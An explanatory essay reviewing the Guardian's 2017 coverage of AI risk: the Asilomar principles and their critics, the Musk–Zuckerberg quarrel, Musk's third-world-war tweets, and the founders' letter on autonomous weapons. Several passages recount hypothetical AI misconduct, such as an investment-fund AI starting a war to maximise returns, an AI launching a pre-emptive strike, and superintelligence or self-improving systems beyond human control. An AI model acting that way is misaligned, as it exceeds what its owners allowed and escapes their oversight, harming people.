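# The Guardian's Coverage of AI Risk in 2017: Asilomar, Musk versus Zuckerberg, and Killer Robots

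## What was the Guardian covering in 2017, and what did it say about the Asilomar AI Principles?

The Guardian is a British daily newspaper with a large international readership online. In 2017 it covered the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through four events. In January the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, held a conference at Asilomar in California. At the end of the month it published the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines for AI research and use. In July Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, quarrelled in public over whether AI threatens humanity. In August 116 founders of AI and robotics companies sent an open letter to the United Nations about weapons that choose their own targets. In November, as diplomats met in Geneva to discuss such weapons, FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about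 tiny killer drones.

The Guardian dealt with AI as a danger to life in its coverage of the four events, but its interest in AI was wider. On 1 November it began a series called "The AI Future", whose first article cited an estimate that AI could add £630bn to the British economy by 2035. Xenogothic's *AI Backlash* (2017), a blog post published the same day, complained that the article talked about "society" when its real subject was what AI means for capitalism.

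Two different fears run through them. One is that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, would pursue goals that differ from ours and be too capable for anyone to stop. People who take this seriously call it an existential risk, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The other fear concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention and don't require superintelligence. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, warned in a comment that FLI printed in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) that armies would be fielding "stupid AI" that couldn't tell combatants from civilians and could be hacked, and that despots and terrorists would use it too.

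States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that limits particular kinds of arms. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the convention to hold formal talks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted a treaty banning these weapons, and headline writers adopted its term "killer robot".

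A Guardian news report describes what happened and who said what, a signed comment piece gives its author's opinion, and only an unsigned editorial gives the newspaper's own view. In 2017 the paper also ran interviews, book reviews and science blogs by academics writing under their own names. The main piece found so far on the Asilomar principles is a blog essay in which two academics criticised them, so it would be misleading to say that the Guardian itself did.

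### The conference and the 23 principles

The conference ran from the evening of Thursday 5 January to midday on Sunday 8 January. *Beneficial AI 2017*, by FLI's Ariel Conn (2017), lists about 150 participants. They included the heads of leading laboratories (Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI), well-known researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Musk, who was also a sponsor. Friday afternoon covered the economics of automating work without leaving people short of income or purpose. Saturday morning was about whether and how anyone would build human-level AI, Saturday afternoon about superintelligence, and Sunday morning about law, policy and ethics.

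FLI began work on the principles before the Asilomar meeting. Its staff read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and condensed it by looking for overlaps. They then surveyed the invited participants and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed each principle and sent back comments, which produced some new principles and, in several cases, competing versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers polled all the attendees on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

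A principle that needs the support of 90% of a room of company executives, academics and campaigners is unlikely to be very specific. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander, who took part, described most of the candidate principles as "generic platitudes". He found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them over lunch. Some people rolled their eyes at the exercise. Others became so invested in it that, by one report Alexander heard, their tables "did everything short of come to blows".

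The final text, which FLI publishes as the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), has three groups of principles. The first five, "Research Issues", cover topics such as funding, openness among researchers and not cutting corners on safety to win a race. The next thirteen, "Ethics and Values", cover topics including safety, privacy, shared prosperity and human control. The last five are "Longer-term Issues".

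Under principle 9, the designers and builders of advanced AI are "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use and misuse, with a responsibility and an opportunity to shape them. Under principle 19, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since experts disagree. Planning for catastrophic and existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact (principle 21), and systems that can improve or copy themselves should be under strict controls (principle 22). The last principle is the only one to name superintelligence, and would allow its development only if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits everyone, "rather than one state or organization".

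Principle 18 is the only one about weapons: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It is weaker than it may look, because it names no state and proposes no treaty, and someone who opposed a ban could sign it in good conscience. It is listed among the thirteen "Ethics and Values" principles, separately from superintelligence, which fits Walsh's view that the weapons race was already under way.

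### The essay by Stilgoe and Maynard

On 1 February 2017, within days of the principles' release, the Guardian published the essay *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI* (Stilgoe and Maynard, 2017). Jack Stilgoe of University College London and Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University both study how societies handle new technologies. FLI lists Maynard as an attendee of the conference.

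Stilgoe and Maynard begin with the meeting's location. Asilomar is famous among scientists for a February 1975 meeting on genetic engineering. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a scholarly critique that makes much the same case as their essay at greater length, recounts the history. Biologists had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some of them, worried about what might escape from the laboratory, called for a voluntary halt. About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, then met at Asilomar and worked out the conditions under which the work could go on. In 1976 those conditions became guidelines for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Many scientists remember the 1975 meeting as a triumph of responsible self-regulation, and holding an AI meeting in the same place invokes that memory. Stilgoe and Maynard bring up the critics' view,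 that experts at Asilomar decided among themselves which questions the public would get to hear about.

Blue and Hogan complain that the public and journalists were missing in 2017. The 1975 meeting did better on journalists, since they mention a handful of reporters among its participants. The house rules at the AI conference discouraged people from describing who had said what. The meeting was hardly secret, because FLI later posted videos of most of the talks, wherever the speaker agreed, but people watching them couldn't ask the speakers awkward questions.

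Whether the public was represented at the conference depends on who counts as the public. The conference had panellists from the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch, and critics of the industry such as Kate Crawford. Blue and Hogan overstate their case. They put attendance at over 1,000, several times what FLI's list allows, and they name Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the big technology companies, among the people conspicuously absent, although FLI's caption to the group photograph places Whittaker in the sitting row. The conference did lack anyone whose job was to represent people with no professional stake in AI. Stilgoe and Maynard think this matters in practice, because scientists who do not ask the public what worries them end up guessing, and the wrong guesses then affect which research gets done. They add that, with populism "trampling expertise into the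 dirt", it is easy to see why scientists might be defensive.

Stilgoe and Maynard call the principles "good stuff" but "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie". They say the principles are hard to argue against because they lack substance, and that they are "short on accountability".

The essay's remaining charge is that talk of apocalypse crowds out more immediate problems. This does not describe the Asilomar document well, since 18 of the 23 principles are not specifically about superintelligence, and the conference spent only one afternoon on the subject. (The preceding workshop for FLI's grant recipients focused more on the long term, with panels on recursive self-improvement and on what could go wrong with human-level AI.) The charge is a better description of what people took away from the meeting, and some of the participants agreed with it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University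 of Washington, signed the principles but told FLI that number 19 "bothers me", because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was far more worried about lost jobs, and about a terrorist programming an AI to kill, than about an AI deciding to kill on its own. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had also attended, told Cade Metz of *Wired* that discussions of superintelligence were "a distraction from what's real".

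### Were the principles short on accountability?

The Asilomar principles don't contain the words "accountable" or "accountability", but several come close to the idea. Under principle 7, if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. Under principle 8, a system that takes part in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a "competent human authority" can audit. Under principle 16, humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI.

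Principle 8 is the strongest of these because it gives somebody outside the developer a right to check, but it applies only to courts. Under principle 7, the victim of a faulty system would learn why the harm happened, but the principle does not settle who should answer for it, to whom, or with what penalty. Principle 9, on responsibility, calls the builders of AI "stakeholders" in its moral consequences. That is an odd word for the people who cause those consequences, since it normally also covers people who are only affected by them.

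Almost every principle uses the word "should". Only three use "must", those on personal liberty, catastrophic risk and self-improving systems, and the text doesn't name anyone to enforce them. So Stilgoe and Maynard were right, and "short on" is a fair description, because the document does include some accountability, though only in a narrow area.

Bill Hibbard made a more specific version of the same complaint on the same day in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017). Hibbard, who writes on AI safety and ethics, had been a guest at FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but not at Asilomar. Hibbard argued that Principles 7 and 8 provide for openness only after something has gone wrong or when a court is involved, although many effects of advanced AI will be too subtle for people to notice. Principle 12 would give people control over the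 data they generate, but Hibbard argued that they cannot use that control sensibly without knowing the purpose of the systems that take in the data. Hibbard also objected that the principles on human values ignore conflicts between people's values. The public would therefore have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles well. Hibbard wanted the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system made public, and refused to sign the principles.

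The organisers had promised less than their critics were asking for. In the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they hoped that the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". Patrick Lin, an ethicist who attended, similarly told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that these were "top level" principles and that clarifying them would take work. FLI also set up a web page, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, where anyone could comment on each principle.

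This is a decent answer to the charge of vagueness, since a list of aspirations doesn't have to be as precise as a statute. But it doesn't answer the complaint about the public well, because the public was invited to discuss the principles only after the participants had voted. People outside could comment on the 23 principles or sign them, and thousands did sign, but they could no longer change which principles were on the list.

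FLI has since moved some way towards its critics. In March 2026 it released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats principle 7 almost word for word and adds that it should also be possible to find out "who is responsible". *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that FLI deliberately invited nobody from the industry to the meeting behind the declaration. According to the article, FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre said the aim was to face the fact that former colleagues now ran the corporations racing to build human-level AI, rather than to redo the Asilomar principles.

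### News of the principles, and two pieces from September

Other outlets treated the principles as news. The Irish Times' *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk endorse new AI code* led with the famous names, and a caption wrongly placed the conference in Boston. GeekWire highlighted the principle on judicial decisions and linked it to existing disputes over racial bias in software that advises judges on sentencing. No equivalent Guardian news report has turned up, but this is only weak evidence that none existed, because the searchable record of the paper's 2017 output has gaps and could easily be missing a short item. If the Guardian ran the essay without a news report, readers who relied on the paper would have first learned of the principles from their critics.

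The balance shifted later in the year, when Max Tegmark, the physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded FLI and opened the Asilomar conference, published *Life 3.0*. Ian Sample, the Guardian's science editor, interviewed Tegmark about what would happen if a superintelligence arrived, and FLI advertised the interview in its *FLI August 2017 Newsletter* (2017). In September Andrew Anthony interviewed Tegmark about the book for the paper, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari reviewed it. The interviews let one of the main people behind the principles make the case himself, at length.

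Harari (2017) disagrees with Stilgoe and Maynard, who thought there was too much talk of apocalypse, less than the review's headline, *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*, suggests. Harari does endorse Tegmark's account of superintelligence, in which the real risk "isn't malice but competence", and agrees that the arrival of such a machine would be an event on a cosmic scale. But Harari writes with most feeling about a nearer danger. Long before any superintelligence, Harari argues, "rather crude and dumb AI" will be good enough to predict people's feelings and manipulate their desires, particularly once it is combined with biotechnology. Surveillance can destroy privacy and democratic institutions without any killer robots, and the result "might be apocalypse by shopping". Harari complains that *Life 3.0* pays too little attention to the combination of AI and biotechnology, but says the book's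 "real problem" is that it soon reaches the limits of what present-day politics can debate and moves on to cosmic questions where many readers will not follow.

Harari disagrees with Stilgoe and Maynard about who is to blame for the lack of public debate. He says AI has hardly registered in politics because voters and politicians understand so little of it, and "scientific ignorance becomes a recipe for political disaster". Stilgoe and Maynard put more of the blame on the experts, for not asking the public. Both have a point, but Harari's diagnosis fits poorly with the rest of his review, which doubts that better information would help much. He asks who will plan for millennia when political systems barely manage to plan for decades, and who will find time for AI "when you have to deal with Donald Trump and Brexit". He expects the important decisions to be made by politicians stoking fear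 of terrorism, shareholders worried about the next quarter and marketing experts, and he suggests no way of stopping them. Stilgoe and Maynard at least proposed holding the public conversation, however awkward.

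## How did the Guardian report the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg?

Stilgoe and Maynard had asked for a public argument about AI. One took place in July 2017, though it was brief and between two billionaires. It began on 15 July in Providence, Rhode Island, where Musk spoke at the summer meeting of the US National Governors Association and took questions from Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, describes an "unusually subdued" Musk calling AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". Musk added that he had access to the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned about it.

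Musk argued that governments should regulate AI before it does harm, because acting afterwards would be too late. Regulators normally arrive late: bad things happen, the public protests, and many years later a government sets up an agency. Musk thought that was bad but survivable in the past, because no earlier failure of this kind had threatened civilisation. This reasoning is sound if AI can do harm that nobody can undo, but for that premise Musk relied heavily on his own access to the technology.

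*Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) takes an example of Musk's from a documentary by Werner Herzog. An investment fund tells its AI only to maximise the value of a portfolio, and the AI bets against consumer companies, buys shares in arms manufacturers and starts a war. According to Vanian, Musk told the governors a similar story. The AI in it does what its owners asked by means they would never have approved, which is close to Tegmark's point that the risk lies in competence rather than malice.

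On Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg was barbecuing in his back garden in Palo Alto and taking questions on Facebook Live when a viewer asked what he made of Musk's fears. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic, that he didn't understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that he thought this was "pretty irresponsible". He said AI would save lives by diagnosing disease and preventing car accidents. *Musk* (Allen, 2017), a short news item on the technology site eTeknix, also quotes him as saying that calls to slow AI down were "really questionable" and that anyone arguing against AI was "arguing against safer cars".

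Early on Tuesday 25 July, Musk replied on Twitter that he had already discussed AI with Zuckerberg, whose understanding of it was "limited". That evening Zuckerberg published a Facebook post about what deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent progress in AI, could do for healthcare and driverless cars. He didn't name Musk, but he mentioned that a Facebook AI paper had just won an award at a "top computer vision conference", which Vanian read as a response to Musk's "limited" comment.

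The two men had in fact talked about AI. Metz (2018) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in November 2014, along with two of Facebook's AI researchers and two other executives, and that the Facebook side spent the meal trying to persuade Musk that he was wrong. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told them, according to Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. A few weeks later, Musk called LeCun to ask him for the names of good AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

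### Did they disagree about the same thing?

Musk and Zuckerberg mostly did not contradict each other, and they could both be right. Musk was talking about machines that did not yet exist and might one day end civilisation, while Zuckerberg was talking about cars and medical diagnosis. A car that avoids accidents saves lives whether or not a superintelligence would be dangerous, and the car's safety record is no evidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

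The two positions come closest in Zuckerberg's remark about slowing down. If regulation delays driverless cars, people die on the roads in the meantime, and anyone who wants regulation has to take those deaths into account. But this is a strange objection to make to the head of Tesla, who told the same governors that driving your own car for anything but recreation would one day seem odd. It also overstates what Musk had asked for, since he suggested that the governors first "learn as much as possible" when they asked how to begin.

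A useful argument between Musk and Zuckerberg would have addressed how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much good the precautions would delay. Neither man gave a figure for either in the remarks that reporters quoted that month.

### The reports by Gibbs and Solon

Gibbs (2017) covered the speech for the Guardian on Monday 17 July in *Elon Musk*, a short, straight report. Gibbs quotes Musk's argument about timing at enough length for a reader to follow it, notes that the warning "appeared to hit home" with several of the 32 governors taking part, and reports Musk's separate worry that a hacker could take over a whole fleet of driverless cars. The headline puts "existential threat" in quotation marks, although Musk doesn't use that phrase in the remarks Gibbs quotes. He says "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation", which means much the same.

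Gibbs quotes only Musk, so the reader learns that a famous businessman thinks AI could end civilisation but cannot tell whether anybody who builds AI agrees. The report also omits the story of the investment fund. Without that or a similar example, the reader has to guess how software could threaten civilisation, and will probably base that guess on films.

Eight days later Solon (2017), in *Killer robots?*, reported the quarrel itself and treated it as comedy. Solon calls the exchange a "public squabble" and "the world's nerdiest fight", and introduces Zuckerberg with the stage direction "Enter Zuckerberg". According to Solon, Musk fears that humans will become second-class citizens or face "a Terminator-style robot uprising". The Terminator comparison has some basis, since Gibbs's article links to an earlier Guardian piece about Musk's "Terminator" fears, but it is the least informative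 way to describe the worry.

The full headline is "Killer robots? Musk and Zuckerberg escalate row over dangers of AI", but neither man was arguing about weapons. The article comes closest to the subject when it quotes Musk's complaint to the governors that people won't react "until people see robots going down the street killing people", by which he meant what it would take to get the public's attention. Campaigners also used "killer robots" to mean autonomous weapons, so the headline made it easy to confuse two separate dangers.

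The last three of the article's fourteen paragraphs are about a satellite. In September 2016 a SpaceX rocket exploded and destroyed AMOS-6, which Facebook had planned to use to bring internet access to parts of Africa. Zuckerberg wrote that he was "deeply disappointed". Solon concludes that Musk, after "depriving African entrepreneurs of internet access", is now "dissing Zuck's intellect", and ends with "Your move, Mark." The passage is funny and suggests why the two men might dislike each other, but it has nothing to do with AI. Zuckerberg responded that same evening with the post about the prizewinning paper, but "Your move, Mark" was still the last line of the version online two weeks later.

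Solon gets nearly all the facts right, though the tweet came two days after the broadcast, not one. The article quotes both men's main remarks, including Zuckerberg's point that car accidents are one of the leading causes of death. An exchange in which one rich technology executive questions another's understanding of technology deserves some mockery, but the mockery takes up space. *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017), a report the same day by the news agency AFP, is not much more probing, but it mentions that Facebook was one of Silicon Valley's largest investors in AI and that Musk had helped to found a non-profit AI company. Solon leaves out what each man had at stake, which a reader would want to know when deciding how far to trust an optimist and a pessimist.

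### What researchers were saying

Neither Gibbs nor Solon quotes an AI researcher, and nor did AFP. Besides the two executives, the only person in Solon's article is the viewer who asked Zuckerberg the question. The omission matters more here than in most business stories because the quarrel came to be about who understood AI. Musk cited his access to advanced systems and then disparaged Zuckerberg's knowledge, and Zuckerberg brought up a prize. An independent expert could have helped readers judge these claims, and reporters elsewhere found experts to quote.

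In *Elon Musk*, a Live Science report on the speech, Ghose cited Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, who thinks the enslavement of humans by robots is pure science fiction. Pedro Domingos, a professor of machine learning at the University of Washington, tweeted "One word: sigh" in response to the speech. He told *Wired* that many researchers had tried to teach Musk and others about "real vs. imaginary dangers of AI", but that apparently "none of it has made a dent".

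The experts did not clearly side with Zuckerberg, although Vanian roughly concluded that they did and Domingos's comments alone might suggest it. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017), published by *Discover* magazine on 19 July, gives a fuller set of answers. Oren Etzioni, whom *Wired* had quoted on Asilomar, was the most hostile to Musk. He again complained of a distraction, this time from jobs and weapons, and said that AI needs regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Toby Walsh also found Musk "alarmist". He had surveyed 300 leading researchers, most of whom thought machines as smart as humans were at least another 50 years away. Yet Walsh agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating at once. He wanted them to regulate the "stupid AI" already in use, with its biased algorithms and its threat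 to privacy, and he thought society would be in trouble if companies like Google and Facebook were still in one piece in twenty years.

Martin Ford, who writes books about automation, took almost the opposite position. He thought Musk's fears were "legitimate" but probably at least 30 to 50 years from coming true. He opposed regulation because he believed the United States must not fall behind China. Two other contributors raised different concerns. Fei-Fei Li, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wanted a wider range of people developing the technology. Raja Chatila, who chaired a professional engineering body's AI ethics initiative, worried more about companies putting growth ahead of society.

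The quarrel involved at least two separate questions, whether superintelligence is a threat worth worrying about and whether governments should regulate AI now, and an expert's answer to one did not determine their answer to the other. Walsh, for example, thought Musk was right about regulation but wrong about the reason for it, a position that does not fit a story about two men on opposite sides. A paragraph on Walsh's view in either Guardian report would have been more informative than the detail about the satellite.

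### From regulation to a third world war

Musk's next warning, on Twitter, was a response to Vladimir Putin, who had said on 1 September that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". *Elon Musk says AI could lead to third world war* (Hern, 2017) reported the warning in the Guardian on 4 September. Musk thought that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the "most likely cause of WW3". He was much less worried about North Korea's nuclear programme, because launching a missile "would be suicide" for its government.

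Hern is wry about the time of Musk's tweet (2.33am in Los Angeles) but takes its content seriously and notes, as the July reports had not, that this danger does not require "the singularity", the supposed moment when machines start to improve themselves beyond human control. Musk described two ways it could happen. A national leader might start the war, or an AI might decide that a pre-emptive strike offered the best chance of victory. The second resembles the story of the investment fund, with a general in place of the fund manager.

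Hern then connects the tweets to the letter on autonomous weapons that Musk had signed in August, and says fear of AI warfare had long driven Musk's public statements. The connection is reasonable but loose, since countries could fight over who leads in AI without using autonomous weapons. In July, Musk had asked American governors to regulate AI, but governors can do very little about a race that includes Russia and China. Hern could have made more of this tension. Ford had used the same race as a reason not to regulate. Hern quotes Musk, Putin and the letter, but nobody who could say which of these conclusions makes more sense. The page ends with a link to Solon's "Killer robots?", the article with the satellite.

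### Whom do British journalists quote about AI?

Three articles about Musk will naturally quote him, so they can't show how the Guardian treated AI in general. The newspaper gave academics plenty of space elsewhere that year, including Stilgoe and Maynard on apocalyptic talk. The best-known study of wider coverage is *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. It combined counts with close reading to analyse eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Its sample is later than the articles by Gibbs, Solon and Hern, so it can only suggest how typical those articles were.

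The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that nearly 60% of UK news articles about AI covered new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was almost twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Musk alone was mentioned in 12% of the articles, about twice the share that relied on government sources, although being mentioned is easier than being used as a source. Left-leaning outlets gave more attention to ethics, including discrimination and privacy, and right-leaning ones to economics and geopolitics.

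By that standard, the July reports look ordinary in whom they quote, but the claim they repeat is less typical. The study mainly criticises journalists for repeating the industry's claims about how valuable AI is, whereas Gibbs repeated an executive's claim about how dangerous it is. Both kinds of reporting are weak because they give the reader an interested party's view with nobody to check it.

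No newer count that includes the Guardian has turned up. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* covers the *New York Times* from January to March 2024, and finds that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of three papers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023, which found their coverage more critical than people had assumed. These findings are compatible, since reporters can quote executives often and still criticise them. David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, told the BBC that journalists wrongly treat AI as "a single entity", a remark that the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* repeats. His complaint fits July 2017 better than any of the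 percentages, because Musk and Zuckerberg meant different things by "AI" and Solon's readers could easily have missed this.

### Where the two men stand in 2026

Musk and Zuckerberg are still on opposite sides, but they are now talking about the same thing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, partly because he feared that humans would lose control of AI systems able to improve themselves. Although Musk now runs his own AI company, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he backed the call. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his reason, that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", which gives every company a motive to make its AI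 safe. He no longer dismisses the subject as doomsday talk, and according to *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026), he thinks companies should put most of their computing power into serving people rather than into a race to build self-improving AI.

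## What did the August letter on killer robots ask for, and how did the Guardian present it?

After the quarrel with Zuckerberg and before the tweets about a third world war, Musk signed an open letter about weapons, which the Future of Life Institute published as *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). The letter is three paragraphs long, and 116 founders from 26 countries had signed it by the day of its release.

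The signatories included famous researchers who had started companies, such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind signed, as did the heads of much smaller firms such as Cafe X Technologies and Legal Robot. The signatories wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because others might repurpose their technology for weapons. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, names Raytheon, Dassault, MiG and BAE Systems among the firms that already had autonomous weapons, or the technology for them, available or in development. None of these four big arms manufacturers signed. The founders made no promises about their own products, not even to turn down military contracts.

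The signatories welcomed the creation of the GGE, praised the choice of the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill to chair it, and offered their engineers' technical advice. They asked states to work hard at preventing an arms race in autonomous weapons, protecting civilians from their misuse and avoiding their destabilising effects, but didn't specify how. The letter closes with a plea to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" and doesn't use the word "ban".

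The founders warned briefly that autonomous weapons would make wars larger and too fast for humans to comprehend, and repeated Walsh's earlier warnings about despots, terrorists and hackers. The reasoning behind these fears is in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which thousands of AI researchers signed. That letter argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them and they would soon reach the black market. It explicitly called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

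Toby Walsh, who had called Musk alarmist in July, collected the founders' signatures. He released the letter in Melbourne at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main gatherings. He sat on the conference's committee and had launched the 2015 letter when it met in Buenos Aires. The conference opened on 21 August, the day the GGE should have begun its first meeting. In the letter, the founders regretted that the meeting had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their dues, and they urged governments to "double their efforts" in November.

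### Did the founders want a ban?

The press release that Walsh's university issued with the letter is much blunter. In its first sentence, the founders urge the UN to address autonomous weapons and "ban their use internationally". Walsh says in the release that he strongly supports a UN ban. Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, the first to sign, wants the weapons "banned on an international scale", and Russell wants a treaty banning them.

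Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar at Yale, thought the letter's vagueness was "clearly intentional". Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, quoted her in The Cipher Brief's *Killer Robots Drive Concern but Odds of Ban Less Clear* (2017). Because many of the same people had signed the explicit demand of 2015, he concluded that the founders agreed on the danger but not on the solution.

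This is plausible but hard to prove from the text alone. Only 19 states had endorsed a ban by then, and a letter meant to speed up slow talks had to appeal to the others too. A founder with customers and investors would also find a vague letter easier to sign. Gariepy and Russell clearly wanted a ban, and Bengio wanted the international community to treat these weapons as it had treated biological, chemical and nuclear ones. For most of the other signatories, the letter is the only evidence of what they wanted.

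### Gibbs's report

The Guardian covered the letter at once. *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots* (Gibbs, 2017) appeared online at 3.01pm London time on Sunday 20 August, one minute past midnight on Monday in Melbourne. The newspaper had probably received the press release under embargo until then. Gibbs's quotations from Walsh and Gariepy match the release word for word. Like the release, the article names Suleyman but not Hassabis, the better-known of DeepMind's two signatories.

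Nearly every part of the headline is slightly inaccurate. Musk signed the letter but did not lead the effort. Walsh organised it, and Gariepy signed first. The published list of signatories is ordered roughly by country, and Musk appears near the end, between the founders of Deepen AI and Carbon Robotics. The press release does list him first among a few notable names, and his name will attract more readers than Walsh's. But the headline gave readers the impression that the letter was another of Musk's warnings, when Walsh, an academic who disagreed with him about superintelligence, had done most of the work.

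"Outright ban" is stronger than anything the founders had jointly written. The phrase appears in the press release, where it describes the position of the 19 states. Gibbs's first sentence also says the founders called for a ban on the "development and use" of killer robots, but in the release they jointly ask only for a ban on use. Gariepy, speaking for himself, wants development banned too. Gibbs quotes both Walsh and Gariepy but leaves out the sentences in which each asks for a ban. With those sentences, he could have reported accurately that the organiser and the first signatory wanted a ban and that the letter itself was less definite.

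On the same day, Morris called the letter "more circumspect" than the press release, although his own headline contained the words "Total Ban". Two days later, Simonite (2017) called the Guardian's and the *Washington Post*'s headlines misleading in a *Wired* article, *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical*. The Guardian's headline was unchanged in a version of its article last modified on 27 November.

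In the Guardian's defence, the organisers wanted people to read the letter as a call for a ban. Conn (2017), in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, announced it on FLI's website in much the same terms as Gibbs. A reporter can reasonably accept an organiser's account of what a letter means, as long as readers can tell whose account it is. People's views on a ban may also have affected how they read the letter. Simonite and Scharre, who both pointed out the missing word, doubted that a ban would work, while Walsh and FLI, who read the letter as calling for a ban, favoured one.

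Gibbs also writes that the founders want "morally wrong" autonomous weapons added to the list of weapons banned under the CCW. The letter contains neither the phrase nor the request. "Morally wrong" comes from Bengio's statement in the press release, which refers to "some other morally wrong weapons (biological, chemical, nuclear)". The word "other" implies that Bengio thinks autonomous weapons are morally wrong, so Gibbs hasn't distorted Bengio's view, but he has attributed Bengio's words to all 116 founders.

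In the same sentence Gibbs mistakenly says that the CCW covers chemical weapons. The CCW, in force since 1983, has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Chemical weapons have a separate treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has its own inspectors. Gibbs may have been misled by Bengio's list, or by Walsh's comparison with "bans on chemical and other weapons". The difference matters for how a ban would work, because the CCW has no inspectors and its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

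Some of the report's other phrases come from the researchers' 2015 letter. Gibbs writes that the founders warned of a third revolution in warfare "after gunpowder and nuclear arms", but only that earlier letter names the first two revolutions. He correctly says that experts had "previously warned" that such weapons were years rather than decades away. He also describes the arms race as already under way, while the founders wrote of preventing one. Morris also thought it had arguably begun.

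The article's most important omission is why the meeting was cancelled. Gibbs writes only that the UN "was forced to delay" it. The founders' letter mentioned the unpaid dues, and including them would have shown readers that the most immediate obstacle to the talks was a shortage of money.

### Existing weapons and the British position

The second half of Gibbs's report is better than the first, and little of it comes from the press release. Under the heading "Science fiction or science fact?" he describes actual machines. Samsung's SGR-A1, a sentry gun on the South Korean side of the Demilitarized Zone, can watch, recognise voices, track a target and fire a machine gun or grenade launcher. BAE's Taranis is an experimental British drone about the size of a Hawk jet. He also covers Russian and American robotic tanks, an American warship called Sea Hunter and Boeing's unmanned submarines. None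 of Gibbs's or Solon's July reports was this concrete, and the examples show why Gariepy could say that autonomous weapons, unlike some other fears about AI, were not science fiction.

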